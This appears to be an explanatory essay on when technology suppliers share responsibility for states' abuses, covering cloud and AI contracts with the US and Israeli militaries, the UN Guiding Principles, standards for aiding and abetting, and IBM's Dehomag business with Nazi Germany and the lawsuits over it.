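# Cloud and AI contracts with militaries: when a technology supplier answers for a state's human rights abuses

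## What the companies sell to militaries and what complicity means

Armed forces and security agencies rent much of their computing from companies that also serve banks, hospitals and online shops. A cloud service is storage, computing power or ready-made software, including AI, that a supplier runs on its own machines and rents to customers. Nearly all of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or repressive uses. A program that transcribes a doctor's dictation can also transcribe an intercepted phone call. Some of the military customers are accused of grave abuses, including unlawful killing, torture and the surveillance of whole populations. Critics of the contracts, including many of the suppliers' own engineers, say the companies share the blame for these abuses.

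Complicity generally means taking part in someone else's wrongdoing by helping with it. The word has an everyday meaning, a stricter one in criminal law, and another in the standards that governments and the UN set for business. People who argue about cloud contracts often shift between these meanings. The same conduct by a company can break no criminal law and still fall short of the business standards.

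### What a military buys

The US military's main cloud contract is a good example of what these companies sell, because the Pentagon has published its terms. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share the contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which Copp and O'Brien (2022) valued at $9 billion for the Associated Press. Individual services then place their own orders, as the Navy did with Google and Oracle in December 2025, according to *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025).

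The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) covers the three usual layers of cloud services. With infrastructure, the customer rents processors, storage and network connections and installs its own choice of software, while the supplier keeps the machines running. The platform layer adds tools for building programs, such as databases. The top layer consists of finished programs that the customer simply uses. The layer matters for complicity. An army that runs its own targeting program on rented servers may tell the supplier nothing about it, but when an army sends a recording to the supplier's transcription service, the supplier's own software transcribes it.

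The contract also requires the suppliers to offer their services at every level of secrecy, on devices that troops carry into the field, and on "closed-loop" networks that can run with no outside connection. The suppliers also provide staff with security clearances, some up to top secret, who advise on the design and configuration of systems and train the users.

*Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* (+972 Magazine, 2025) describes what Israel's defence ministry bought from Microsoft, drawing on commercial files from the ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In the first year of the Gaza war, translation made up about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services, and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which Microsoft resells, made up about a quarter. The ministry also bought speech-to-text conversion and automatic document analysis.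 About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from public networks. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support.

AI services need stored data to work on. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that by July 2024 the Israeli military kept more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, around 350 times the storage needed to hold every book in the Library of Congress. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that the military transcribes and translates phone calls, texts and audio messages, searches the text for terms and patterns, such as one person giving another directions, and then checks the results against its own targeting systems. Another officer reported seeing targeting mistakes based on bad machine translation from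 Arabic to Hebrew. These are the accounts of individual officers, and the military told the same reporters that its AI tools made intelligence more accurate. Still, the translation errors show why a ready-made AI service is harder to treat as neutral than storage is, since the supplier's product generates the words on which somebody acts.

In Maven, the US military's AI-enabled system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, Palantir's image recognition software scans satellite and drone footage and flags possible targets, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026).

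Language models are militaries' newest and fastest-growing purchase. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put advanced AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". By then, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for less sensitive work, over five months. The Miami Herald judged the deals with cloud companies less significant than those with OpenAI and Google over their models, since a cloud company may only host another firm's model.

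A company that sells a server may have no further involvement with it after the sale. A cloud company keeps running the service and bills for it each month, so it learns more about its customer than a hardware seller does and can switch the service off, at least on networks it controls.

### What the supplier can see

Cloud companies distinguish a customer's content from the other data they handle. The *Data Privacy FAQs* of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, define customer content as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer puts into its services, together with any results the customer computes from them. The definition excludes account information and the names, tags and access permissions that customers attach to their storage and machines. AWS prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customer data unless the customer asks or the company needs access to prevent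 fraud and abuse or to comply with the law.

Billing records show which unit holds a subscription, which products it uses, which country its data is stored in and how quickly its use is growing. +972 Magazine's figures on the proportions of translation and GPT-4 use all came from commercial records of this kind. According to the same records, the Israeli army's monthly use of Microsoft's AI services was seven times its pre-war level in October 2023 and 64 times that level by March 2024. Mednick and colleagues, using a different baseline, put the March peak at nearly 200 times. An account manager can notice such a jump without opening any files, but the figures alone do not show whether the army was translating intercepted calls or equipment manuals.

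Cloud companies avoid looking at customers' content largely as a matter of policy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had investigated an Israeli military customer using Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had never opened the customer's files. This restraint is defensible because a bank or a newspaper would not rent storage from a firm that reads what it stores, and because it protects dissidents' files as well as an army's. But it also makes it harder for suppliers to enforce their own rules. Most cloud companies have an acceptable use policy, the contract terms that say what a customer may not do with a service, and a firm that never looks at content has to learn of a breach from billing patterns, its own staff or the press.

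On a disconnected network, the supplier may not even see detailed billing patterns. Engineers who work alongside the customer can see much more, but secrecy rules limit whom they can tell. The Pentagon's contract forbids suppliers to disclose non-public information, including information about its data processing, to anyone without authorisation. A cleared engineer who sees something alarming may therefore be unable to tell the colleagues at headquarters who handle human rights complaints.

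### Four kinds of responsibility

A state that tortures or unlawfully kills people is responsible under international law, even if it rents its computers from a company. Any responsibility the supplier has is in addition to the state's. States also have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, which gives the supplier's home government a reason to regulate what the supplier sells abroad.

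Criminal liability means that a prosecutor brings a charge and a court can punish. It can fall on individual directors, managers and engineers, and in some countries on the company itself. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals.

Civil liability means that victims can sue for compensation. These suits often rely on ordinary national law about harm, without mentioning human rights. For decades, foreigners suing in the United States also used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear their civil claims for violations of international law. In the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the majority held that judges may not create new claims under the statute, which rules out using it to sue a supplier for aiding and abetting. The decision does not affect criminal prosecution or claims under other countries' laws.

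Responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles, the 2011 UN standard on business and human rights, is the broadest of the four and has the weakest consequences. It applies to every company, even where local law is silent or permits the abuse. The principles are not binding law, no court enforces them, and the UN commentary on them separates this responsibility from legal liability.

### What the Guiding Principles ask of a supplier

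The core demand is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses the harm its business may be involved in, acts to prevent it, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it. This should start while the contract is being negotiated and be repeated when circumstances change, for instance when a customer goes to war. For technology firms, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, extends the assessment from design and promotion through sale, licensing and contracting to the customer's use of the product.

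What the company should do next depends on how it is involved. John Ruggie (2016), who wrote the principles, distinguished companies that cause harm from those that contribute to it and those linked to it without contributing.

A company causes harm when its own activity does the damage, as a cloud firm would if it unlawfully spied on its own staff. The company should stop the activity and provide or cooperate in a remedy for the people it harmed.

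A company contributes to harm when its own conduct helps bring about harm that someone else inflicts. It should end its contribution, use whatever influence it has to reduce the remaining harm, and help remedy the harm already done. This category can be wide in technology, where OHCHR B-Tech includes some cases in which a third party uses the company's product to do the harm.

A company is directly linked to a harm when it has not contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. This might apply to a company that provides a standard storage account where a police force keeps unlawfully collected files. The company should try to prevent or lessen the harm, but it does not have to pay for the remedy.

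Disputes over cloud contracts tend to be about whether the company contributed to an abuse or was only linked to it. The principles provide no formula for deciding this. Practitioners usually place the company on a sliding scale according to how much it made the abuse easier, whether it should have foreseen the abuse, and how good its precautions were. A company can move from being linked toward contributing without changing what it sells, if evidence of abuse accumulates and it does nothing.

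Influence, which the principles call leverage, is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company should use any influence it has and, if it lacks influence, look for ways to gain it, perhaps by acting with others. Much of a supplier's influence depends on the terms of its contract. For surveillance firms, an International Bar Association article recommends binding agreements on end use, outside impact assessments before deployment and clauses that allow termination for misuse. Without such clauses, a firm that suspends a service may breach its contract.

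If influence fails and cannot be increased, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. For example, an army's cloud account may also hold its hospital records. The principles make some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, one that provides something essential to the business for which there is no reasonable alternative, but even then, the more severe the abuse, the less time the company can wait for change. A company that stays should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm, and should accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

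This requires a company to consider leaving, so it can satisfy the principles for a time while still serving an abusive customer. Critics find that too lenient. The defence is that a supplier that has left can no longer press for change, and the customer may move its data elsewhere. This argument holds only while the supplier is actually pressing for change.

### Aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting is the legal form of complicity in which someone gives practical help, encouragement or moral support to another's crime. A prosecutor has to prove that someone else committed a crime, that the accused's help had a substantial effect on it, and that the accused had the required state of mind.

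Courts disagree about what a helper must know or intend to be liable for assisting a crime. Under the knowledge standard, it is enough that the helper knew its help would assist the crime, while the stricter purpose standard requires that it meant to assist. The United Nations commentary of 2011 found that the weight of international criminal case law favoured the knowledge standard. That case law grew out of the trials after the Second World War and the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. But the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court uses the phrase "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and lawyers still argue about how much this requires beyond knowledge. US courts have also split between the two standards in civil suits.

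A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. An army's intelligence branch records the phone calls of everyone in a territory it occupies. It rents storage and transcription from a cloud firm on standard terms. Interrogators search the transcripts for critics of the occupation, arrest them and torture some of them.

**The crime** in the example is the torture. The prosecutor must prove that it took place, although the torturers need not have stood trial. Recording everyone's calls may well violate the right to privacy, but mass surveillance alone is not one of the crimes the International Criminal Court tries. Killing is not always a crime either, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters. The Pentagon's contract document names "greater lethality" among the benefits of shared cloud computing, so a supplier that reads it knows its product will help soldiers kill, but that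 is not yet knowledge of a crime.

The interrogators found their victims by searching the archive, and the firm stored it and produced the transcripts. Help can have a substantial effect without being indispensable, which weakens the argument the firm's lawyers would make, that storage is a commodity the army could have bought from a competitor. It would also matter whether the army could have kept so many calls on its own machines, and armies do run out of room. An Israeli colonel in charge of military computing told a conference in 2024 that the Gaza war had exhausted her systems' capacity and led the army to turn to commercial suppliers. If the firm had held only the army's payroll, its work would have had no link to the torture. The analysis so far is the same under either standard.

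**The state of mind.** Here the date matters, since help given before the firm knew of the crime does not become criminal afterwards.

| Time | What the firm's managers know | Knowledge standard | Purpose standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | The customer is an intelligence branch that wants a great deal of storage | Not met | Not met |
| Month 6 | An engineer reports that the files are the calls of an entire population | Probably not met: the managers know of a privacy abuse, not of torture | Not met |
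| Month 12 | Credible reports describe the torture of people whom the army found through the transcripts | Arguably met from here on, and more clearly with each month of service | Not met on these facts alone |
| Month 18 | Interrogators ask for a tool that ranks callers for arrest, and the firm builds it | Met | Arguable: a court might infer intent from the design |

Most of the controversy is over the row for month 12, where the firm wants its fee and would be just as happy if the army tortured nobody. Those who favour the purpose standard say that such a firm is doing business and has not joined in a crime, and that a looser rule would expose every supplier of an unpleasant government to liability, even the electricity company. Critics reply that an indifferent supplier can do as much damage as a malicious one, and that the requirement of substantial help already protects the electricity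 company. A firm can also have both a profit motive and a criminal purpose, because if its contract depends on the interrogators' success, it may want them to succeed for that reason.

Complicity also depends on whose knowledge counts. If the engineer in month 6 had learned of the torture and told nobody, the engineer might be at risk of liability while the directors were not. Legal systems differ on when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Many treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, so refusing to look at content is safe only for a firm that has no particular reason to look.

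Under the Guiding Principles, the firm's responsibilities change earlier. By month 6 it is at least directly linked to an abuse of privacy and should use its influence, for instance by demanding an explanation or suspending the transcription. By month 18 it is contributing to torture and should stop and help provide a remedy, whether or not any prosecutor investigates.

### Four questions for every case

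All these tests draw on much the same facts, and four questions bring them out.

1. *What was supplied?* Bare storage, a ready-made AI service, a custom-built tool and an engineer's time are different kinds of help, even when a single contract covers them all.
2. *How close did it come to the abuse?* The answer can run from a payroll system in the same ministry to the list from which soldiers made their arrests. Proof that a particular service fed a particular killing or arrest is usually the hardest evidence to get.
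3. *What did the firm know, and when?* This includes who inside the firm knew, what its billing records would have told anyone who checked, and at what date outside reports became too specific to dismiss.
4. *What could it have done?* A firm might have refused the sale, written stricter terms, asked questions, suspended one service or left altogether. Each option depends on the contract and on whether the machines were still under the firm's control.

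## IBM's business with Nazi Germany

IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag (Deutsche Hollerith-Maschinen Gesellschaft), supplied the Nazi state with the most advanced data-processing equipment of its day, from Hitler's first months in power into the war. Its punched-card machines tabulated the German population, served the army and the railways, and helped the SS manage concentration camp labour. Historians had long known this when the American journalist Edwin Black published *IBM and the Holocaust* in February 2001. Black went much further, accusing IBM of knowingly helping to organise the murder of Europe's Jews.

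Lawyers who sued IBM over its business in apartheid South Africa cited this history, as do critics of today's cloud contracts. Few people dispute that Dehomag did the work or that IBM wanted the profits. But people still argue about whether the Nazis found their victims with the machines or through clerks using ordinary registers, and about how much IBM's New York headquarters knew and controlled once the killing had begun.

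### From questionnaire to total

Clerks took eight years to tabulate the 1880 US census, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Herman Hollerith, a Census Bureau employee, built machines to shorten the job, and the bureau used them for the 1890 census. His method recorded each answer on a form as a hole in a stiff paper card. The hole's position represented the answer, so a machine could detect and count it.

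The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has a copy of a card from the German census of 1933. The card has 60 numbered columns, each containing the digits 0 to 9. Labels along one edge assign the columns to 28 kinds of information, including district, age, religion, occupation and number of children.

Census workers collected the answers on paper, door to door. At the statistical office, clerks translated each answer into a number and punched it into the right column. A 1933 photograph in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* shows women working at the census bureau beneath a board that lists the codes, including 3 for Jews.

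Two more machines, a sorter and a tabulator, then turned the cards into statistics. An official might want to know how many Jewish doctors, tailors and shopkeepers live in a town. All the codes in this example except the 3 are fictitious.

| Card | Religion | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (Protestant) | 47 (doctor) |
| B | 3 (Jewish) | 52 (tailor) |
| C | 3 (Jewish) | 47 (doctor) |
| D | 2 (Catholic) | 47 (doctor) |
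| E | 3 (Jewish) | 47 (doctor) |
| F | 3 (Jewish) | 61 (shopkeeper) |

The sorter reads one column at a time and drops each card into the pocket for the digit punched there. On the religion column, A lands in pocket 1, D in pocket 2, and B, C, E and F in pocket 3. The operator takes the cards from pocket 3 and runs them again on the last digit of the occupation code, which puts them in the order F, B, C, E. A run on the first digit then puts C and E in pocket 4, B in pocket 5 and F in pocket 6, so the codes are now in the order 47, 47, 52, 61. The tabulator counts cards until the occupation code changes, prints a total and starts again, so the official gets a count of two doctors, one tailor and one shopkeeper.

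Anyone could do this faster by eye with six cards, but doing it by eye with tens of millions would take a huge number of clerks. The official could also use the same cards to answer a new question the next day.

The printed result contains no names because the 1933 card could record only digits. A serial number on the card could have led back to the paper form. But to arrest doctor C, the police would have needed that form or some other list, and if they already had either, they would not have needed the card. Much of the historians' disagreement with Black is about this point.

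### Leased machines and made-to-order cards

Willy Heidinger, a German adding-machine salesman, founded Dehomag in 1910 to supply Hollerith's machines under licence. German hyperinflation after the First World War disrupted the arrangement. In 1922 Thomas J. Watson, head of the American firm soon renamed IBM, made a deal that gave his company 90% of Dehomag, according to the statistics magazine Significance.

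Dehomag leased and maintained its machines and sold customers the punched cards. Each card permanently recorded one person's answers, so customers had to buy new ones for every new survey. The cards were made to order. The 1933 card has the name of the Prussian statistical office at one end and Dehomag's name and Berlin address at the other.

Dehomag was in a position to know more about its customers' work than a typewriter seller would, because somebody had to decide what each column meant and set up the machines to match. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *131 III 153* (2004) concerns a suit that Roma survivors brought in Geneva. It reports that appeal judges thought it plausible that IBM had known its Nazi customers' needs in detail, since it had to work out the best way to use the machines it leased them. The ruling was about jurisdiction and no judge tested the evidence, but the reasoning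 seems right as far as it goes. Dehomag almost certainly knew that a census counted Jews, and it was willing to be associated with the work publicly. A poster in German History in Documents and Images' *Advertisement by the Dehomag Company for Hollerith Punch Cards* promotes the cards from the 1933 census.

Leasing also gave the supplier some power, because the machines would soon be useless without cards or repairs. But it is doubtful how far IBM could have used that power. In a review of Black's book for Times Higher Education, the historian David Cesarani noted that Watson had to fight to stop the Nazis from taking a controlling interest in Dehomag or promoting alternatives to it. The regime was evidently thinking about how to manage without IBM.

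IBM did not want to leave Germany anyway. According to Black, Watson approved an investment in 1933 that raised IBM's capital there from 400,000 to 7 million Reichsmarks and paid for a factory in Berlin. Black writes that Germany soon became IBM's second-largest market.

### What the machines did for the regime

The June 1933 census recorded people's religion, as earlier German censuses had. The government could use the machine totals to see how many Jews lived in a given city. Black claims that the 1933 count also raised the official estimate of Jews in Germany from about half a million to about two million. This is hard to reconcile with the regime's own later figures. The next census, which counted by ancestry, found 318,320 people with at least one Jewish grandparent. Many Jews had emigrated by then, but far too few to explain the difference, and the later count also included Austria.

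The government postponed that next census from 1938 after annexing Austria, and held it on 17 May 1939. Every household had to fill in an extra card that asked about Jewish grandparents, in line with the Nuremberg race laws of 1935. Nicolai Zimmermann, in *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, a study for the German Federal Archives, describes how officials threatened heavy penalties for false answers and promised secrecy, with a sealed envelope for returning the card. Dehomag equipment processed the results, but the extra cards were paper forms that people filled in by hand with names, dates of birth and addresses. They were not punched cards, and confusing the two overstates IBM's part.

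The armed forces were also large customers. Cesarani accepted that the army used IBM equipment extensively as it prepared for war. The law professor Anthony Sebok (2001), in a column that shares the book's title, *IBM and the Holocaust*, took Black to have shown uses that ranged from troop transport to air raids and slave labour. Black's own wording can be more extreme. A favourable review in The Christian Science Monitor, *An eager vendor in deadly computations*, repeats his line that cards tracked "every Nazi combat order, bullet and troop movement". Nobody could prove that cards tracked every bullet. Even a much more modest claim would make IBM a supplier to a war of aggression, which is grave, but not the same as supplying a genocide.

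The railways are more directly connected to the genocide, since trains carried Jews to the death camps. Cesarani did not dispute that Hollerith machines helped run the railways. Black later added that IBM's New York office set up a Polish subsidiary, Watson Business Machines, after the German invasion of 1939. He says the subsidiary handled railway traffic data in occupied Poland, ran a card-printing shop near the Warsaw Ghetto and sent its earnings to New York through Geneva. One of Black's witnesses, Leon Krzemieniecki, worked in the railway administration and remembered that the machines had English labels. The labels are evidence of where the machines came from, but they cannot show what anyone in New York knew about the trains.

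Black also holds that every concentration camp had a Hollerith department and that the camps could not have handled their numbers without IBM. The first claim is wrong about Auschwitz. Franciszek Piper, head of research at the Auschwitz memorial, said in the Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum's *IBM in Auschwitz Concentration Camp?* (2001) that the camp had no Hollerith machine and did not keep its prisoner records on punched cards. Some prisoner documents there bear a stamp showing that their data had been entered into the Hollerith system, but Piper explained that these papers came with prisoners from other camps, such as Mauthausen. He corrected himself on another point, because research by Marek Orski showed that the Stutthof camp had set up a Hollerith department in August 1944.

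The headquarters of the SS camp system began using Hollerith machines in 1942. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS used them to keep track of living prisoners, especially their trades. If one camp needed tailors, the SS could use the machines to find out which other camps had them. The museum explains this to correct the mistaken belief that the machines picked out victims for killing. But this use hardly clears the supplier, because the SS was allocating slave labour, which killed prisoners in great numbers and for which the Allies convicted Nazi officials after the war. Of the uses that historians accept, including the two censuses, this one links the equipment most closely to a crime.

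### Registers or machines

Black's central argument is that the Nazis had to identify the Jews before they could rob, confine, deport and kill them. The website for his book *IBM and the Holocaust* describes this task as "a cross-tabulation and organizational challenge so monumental" that it called for machines.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum rejects this. The Germans and their collaborators found Jews through local knowledge and paper records, including the membership lists of Jewish communities, parish registers for converts, tax files and police files. Officials ordered Jews to declare themselves, and many complied because they feared the consequences of refusing. Neighbours pointed people out, and some informers took rewards. From September 1941, Jews in Germany over the age of six also had to wear a yellow star. Cesarani, who thought that Black had already proved plenty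 of wrongdoing by IBM, also argued that the machines only sped up the processing of information that people had collected.

The 1939 census is the best evidence for the opposing view, because its forms contained exactly what the police would have wanted. In *Die restlose Erfassung* (1984), a book about how the Nazi state registered people, Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth argued that information people had given in the census under a promise of statistical secrecy ended up in the police registers. They wrote the book soon after a boycott movement and the constitutional court had stopped a planned West German census in 1983, partly because the authorities meant to check the answers against residents' registers. The Jewish Virtual Library similarly describes the 1939 census as the basis for a national register of Jews, which was then one of the sources for deportation lists.

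Later archival work has confirmed part of this. Exner (2002), in *Die Volkszählung von 1939 in Deutschland und Österreich*, reports the findings of the historian Jutta Wietog, who examined the surviving German files. Wietog found that census data could have reached the Gestapo, the secret police who carried out the deportations, through the residents' registers. But she found no document showing that it did, and deportation lists do not usually include the source of their information. The Gestapo also had other sources, above all the membership lists it forced Jewish communities to hand over.

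The police registration offices received the ancestry forms in April and May 1941, and the mass deportations from Germany began that autumn. Zimmermann gives the late arrival as one reason why the police are unlikely to have used the forms to prepare deportations. Exner thinks there was enough time to transfer the data, but that many of the addresses would have been out of date. Exner is more convincing about the timing, since five or six months is ample for copying cards. The outdated addresses are a stronger reason to doubt that the police used the forms, especially for Vienna.

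More than nine in ten Austrian Jews lived in Vienna, where the Nazis drove many of them out of their homes and crowded them into certain streets in three districts. The addresses families had given in the May 1939 census could soon be out of date. In September 1939 the city's Jewish community, by then under the control of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who later organised deportations across Europe, summoned its members to register in person. It recorded 65,822 people. Exner thinks it very probably took down their addresses too, which would have given the deporters the information they needed without the census. She calls the statisticians willing helpers of the regime, but concludes that historians can neither prove nor rule out that they had a direct role, because many police files no longer exist.

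Even if someone proved that census forms were used to compile the deportation lists, this would establish little about IBM's role, because the forms were handwritten and a clerk could copy names from them without using a Dehomag machine. The machines might have helped to choose which forms to pull, but the evidence for this is thin.

It is doubtful that the German state needed punched cards. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science has a project on why Prussia, which made up nearly three-fifths of the old German Empire, resisted them for more than two decades. In the 1860s, the Prussians had built an efficient system for compiling censuses by hand, with new paper tools and a trained workforce.

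The argument that the Nazis could have managed without IBM is weaker than it sounds, because help can be substantial without being indispensable. A much stronger argument is that the machines had little to do with finding victims, which casts doubt on whether IBM's help contributed to the crime against them at all.

### The Netherlands and France

Black tried to measure the effect of the machines by comparing two occupied countries. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, against about a quarter of those in France. Black attributes the difference to the Nazis being able to use IBM technology in the Netherlands but not in France.

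Jewish death rates in the Netherlands and France did differ, but two countries are a very small sample, and these two differed in nearly every other relevant way. Cesarani lists the character of the occupations, the terrain and the timing of the deportations. A civilian Nazi administration governed the Netherlands. In France, the German army ran the occupied north, and a French government kept its own territory in the south until November 1942. Jews hiding in the Netherlands were in flat, crowded country between Germany and the sea, while France had mountains, large thinly populated areas, and borders with Switzerland and Spain.

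The comparison would have another problem even if the two countries had been alike in those respects. The Dutch had excellent population registers, and in 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register as well. The Netherlands therefore had both good machines and good paper records, so we cannot tell from its death rate which of them mattered.

Eastern Europe is a better test of the machines' effect. About 4.5 million of the 6 million Jews whom the Nazis murdered lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, often in mostly Jewish communities that the Germans could easily find. The museum doubts that census machines were available in those regions. Black disputes this for Poland and says that IBM companies supplied equipment for new counts there. The shooting squads that murdered Jews across the Soviet territories from June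 1941 did not use tabulations. If machines drove the death rate, the east should have been among the safer places, but the death rate in Poland was higher than in the Netherlands.

### What New York knew and controlled

Watson, president of both IBM and the International Chamber of Commerce, arranged for the Chamber to hold its 1937 meeting in Berlin. He had tea with Hitler on 28 June, and a photograph survives. The regime gave him a medal, the Order of the German Eagle. Black treats the visit as highly significant. Cesarani thought it unremarkable for its time, a year after the Berlin Olympics, and accused Black of "backshadowing", or judging people as though they should have known what would happen later.

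After the pogrom of November 1938 known as Kristallnacht, Watson wrote Hitler a mild protest, which went to the wrong address. Watson's biographers say that he then wanted to distance himself and IBM from Germany, but that the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, talked him out of it. He sent the medal back in June 1940, after Germany had attacked western Europe and American opinion had turned. This infuriated his German managers. They already had a grievance, because IBM had been disguising Dehomag's profits as losses to avoid German tax, which cost Heidinger money. When they tried to break away, Watson could have let them go, but he fought to keep the company.

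The protest of 1938 shows that IBM's president knew about violent persecution, and he stayed in business with the persecutors. But knowing about persecution is different from knowing about a plan for murder. The Geneva judges noted that Hitler had announced his intentions towards Jews from 1933, and that his intentions towards the Roma were clear from 1938. Cesarani pointed out, however, that scholars have long debated what Hitler's objectives were in 1933, and that 10,000 Jewish refugees chose to return to Germany in 1935. Systematic mass killing began only in the summer of 1941.

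By then IBM's New York headquarters was losing control of Dehomag. American firms could legally trade with Germany until the two countries went to war in December 1941. After that a German official, the Custodian of Enemy Property, took charge of Dehomag. He protected IBM's ownership, so IBM had a valuable company to reclaim after the war, but according to Sebok the German government held practical control. The central weakness in the case against the parent company is that New York plainly controlled Dehomag only before the genocide began, and it is unclear how much control it had during the genocide.

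Black tries to close that gap with his wartime evidence, the part of the book that impressed even hostile readers. He documents that IBM in America kept supplying cards and services to customers in Nazi Europe, against Allied rules on trading with the enemy. Cesarani called the evidence "shocking". Sebok notes that as late as 1943 the US government suspected IBM of still communicating with its German subsidiary. But trading with the enemy is an offence against one's own country, and a company can commit it by selling office equipment for an enemy's post office. Sebok thought the best case against IBM was for treason, not human rights offences.

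Reviewers who accepted much of the evidence objected to the way Black presented it. *Did a Company and a Machine Spawn Evil?* (American Heritage, 2001) criticized his "hyperbolic overreaching". Cesarani found the supposed alliance between IBM and the Nazis unconvincing because Watson had systematically deceived them about tax. He thought the book had shown, "with devastating clarity", the more ordinary point that capitalism is amoral.

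IBM replied in February 2001 that the Nazi authorities had taken control of Dehomag before and during the war, as they had with hundreds of foreign-owned firms, and that the war had destroyed or scattered most of Dehomag's records. It said it had given the records it had to New York University and to Hohenheim University in Stuttgart, and it promised to examine any new and verifiable information. *IBM*, a report in the German trade magazine ChannelPartner, contains the text of the reply. When Black added new material in 2002, IBM said it saw no proof that it had enabled the Holocaust.

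IBM's defense that the Nazis controlled Dehomag is reasonable for the years after 1941, but weak for the 1930s, when Watson visited Germany regularly, and for 1940, when he resisted his managers' attempt to take Dehomag out of American hands. On these points Black's account has held up better than IBM's.

### The lawsuits

IBM escaped prosecution after the war. Cesarani argues that this was because it could provide the Allies with intelligence and they needed its services for reconstruction. By contrast, a British military court hanged the man whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B.

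The first civil suit came 56 years later, when five survivors brought a class action in a federal court in Brooklyn on the weekend that Black's book came out. News On 6 reported that their lawyers filed it on Saturday, 10 February 2001, although some accounts give a slightly different date. The survivors sued under the Alien Tort Statute and asked the court to stop IBM from destroying records and to award them the profits from its conduct.

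To get past the filing deadline, the survivors argued that IBM had concealed the facts since the war, which can extend a deadline under American law. Sebok thought the substance of the claim was a bigger problem. It would be hard to prove that the American company had intended to help commit crimes before 1940, and harder to prove that it had controlled its subsidiary much after that. Without intent or control, the survivors could claim only that IBM had profited from a murderous state, which the statute did not make unlawful. Their lawyers cited one piece of evidence that did bear on intent, Heidinger's pride in giving Hitler data for "corrective interventions" in the population, but it came from the German side.

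The suit ended without a ruling. In 2000, German companies had agreed to pay into a fund for victims on condition that contributors would face no further claims, and IBM's German subsidiary was a contributor. Germany complained that the suit broke the agreement. According to JTA's *IBM Holocaust suit dropped*, the lawyers were withdrawing the suit on 29 March 2001 so that Germany would have no excuse for holding back payments to survivors. Their leader, Michael Hausfeld, called the German position "pure blackmail" and said they might sue again if IBM did not open its archives. They never sued again, and the US Supreme Court's 2026 Cisco decision has since closed that route.

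The Geneva case lasted longer. On 31 January 2002 the association Gypsy International Recognition and Compensation Action (GIRCA) sued IBM on behalf of five Roma who had survived camps and ghettos and lost close relatives there. It chose Geneva because IBM had its European headquarters in an office there. GIRCA argued that the office had coordinated technical help to the Nazis between 1935 and 1945 and was therefore an accomplice in crimes against humanity.

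IBM objected that the Geneva courts had no jurisdiction, and a lower court agreed in 2003. Appeal judges reversed that decision in June 2004. JTA's *New details about IBM aid to Nazis in WWII* quotes the passage in which they found it reasonable to infer that IBM's technical assistance had made the Nazis' crimes easier. In December 2004 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the appeal ruling and said that IBM might have been complicit in genocide through its Geneva office.

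The ruling concerned jurisdiction and made no finding against IBM. When the facts that give a Swiss court jurisdiction would also decide the case, the judges provisionally accept the claimant's version if it is plausible and leave proof for the trial. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court said expressly that it was not prejudging the outcome. GIRCA's version also came mainly from Black's book, so the ruling is not independent support for the book.

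The case then failed because it was filed too late. A Geneva court ruled this in April 2005, an appeal court agreed in February 2006, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *132 III 661* (2006) ended the case on 14 August 2006. Swiss law at the time gave victims no more than ten years from the harmful act to claim compensation, unless the act was also a crime with a longer time limit. GIRCA argued that crimes against humanity have no time limit. Swiss law had contained that rule since 1 January 1983, but parliament applied it only to crimes that could still be prosecuted on that date, and the limit for anything IBM had done by 1945 had run out long before then.

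The judges refused to apply a longer time limit from foreign criminal law, noting that GIRCA had chosen to sue under Swiss law. They also rejected the argument from international law. Switzerland had ratified neither the UN nor the European convention that abolished time limits for such crimes, and international law forbids making criminal law harsher for acts already committed.

IBM had also argued that the Nazis had taken over its subsidiary and that it could not be held responsible for how they used the machines, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Swiss judges did not rule on that defence. GIRCA said the ruling ended the case before its merits were considered, History News Network's *Swiss high court rejects Gypsy Holocaust suit versus IBM, cites time limit* reported. No court has ruled on whether IBM was complicit in Nazi crimes.

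## Suppliers tried as accomplices: poison gas, chemicals and surveillance software

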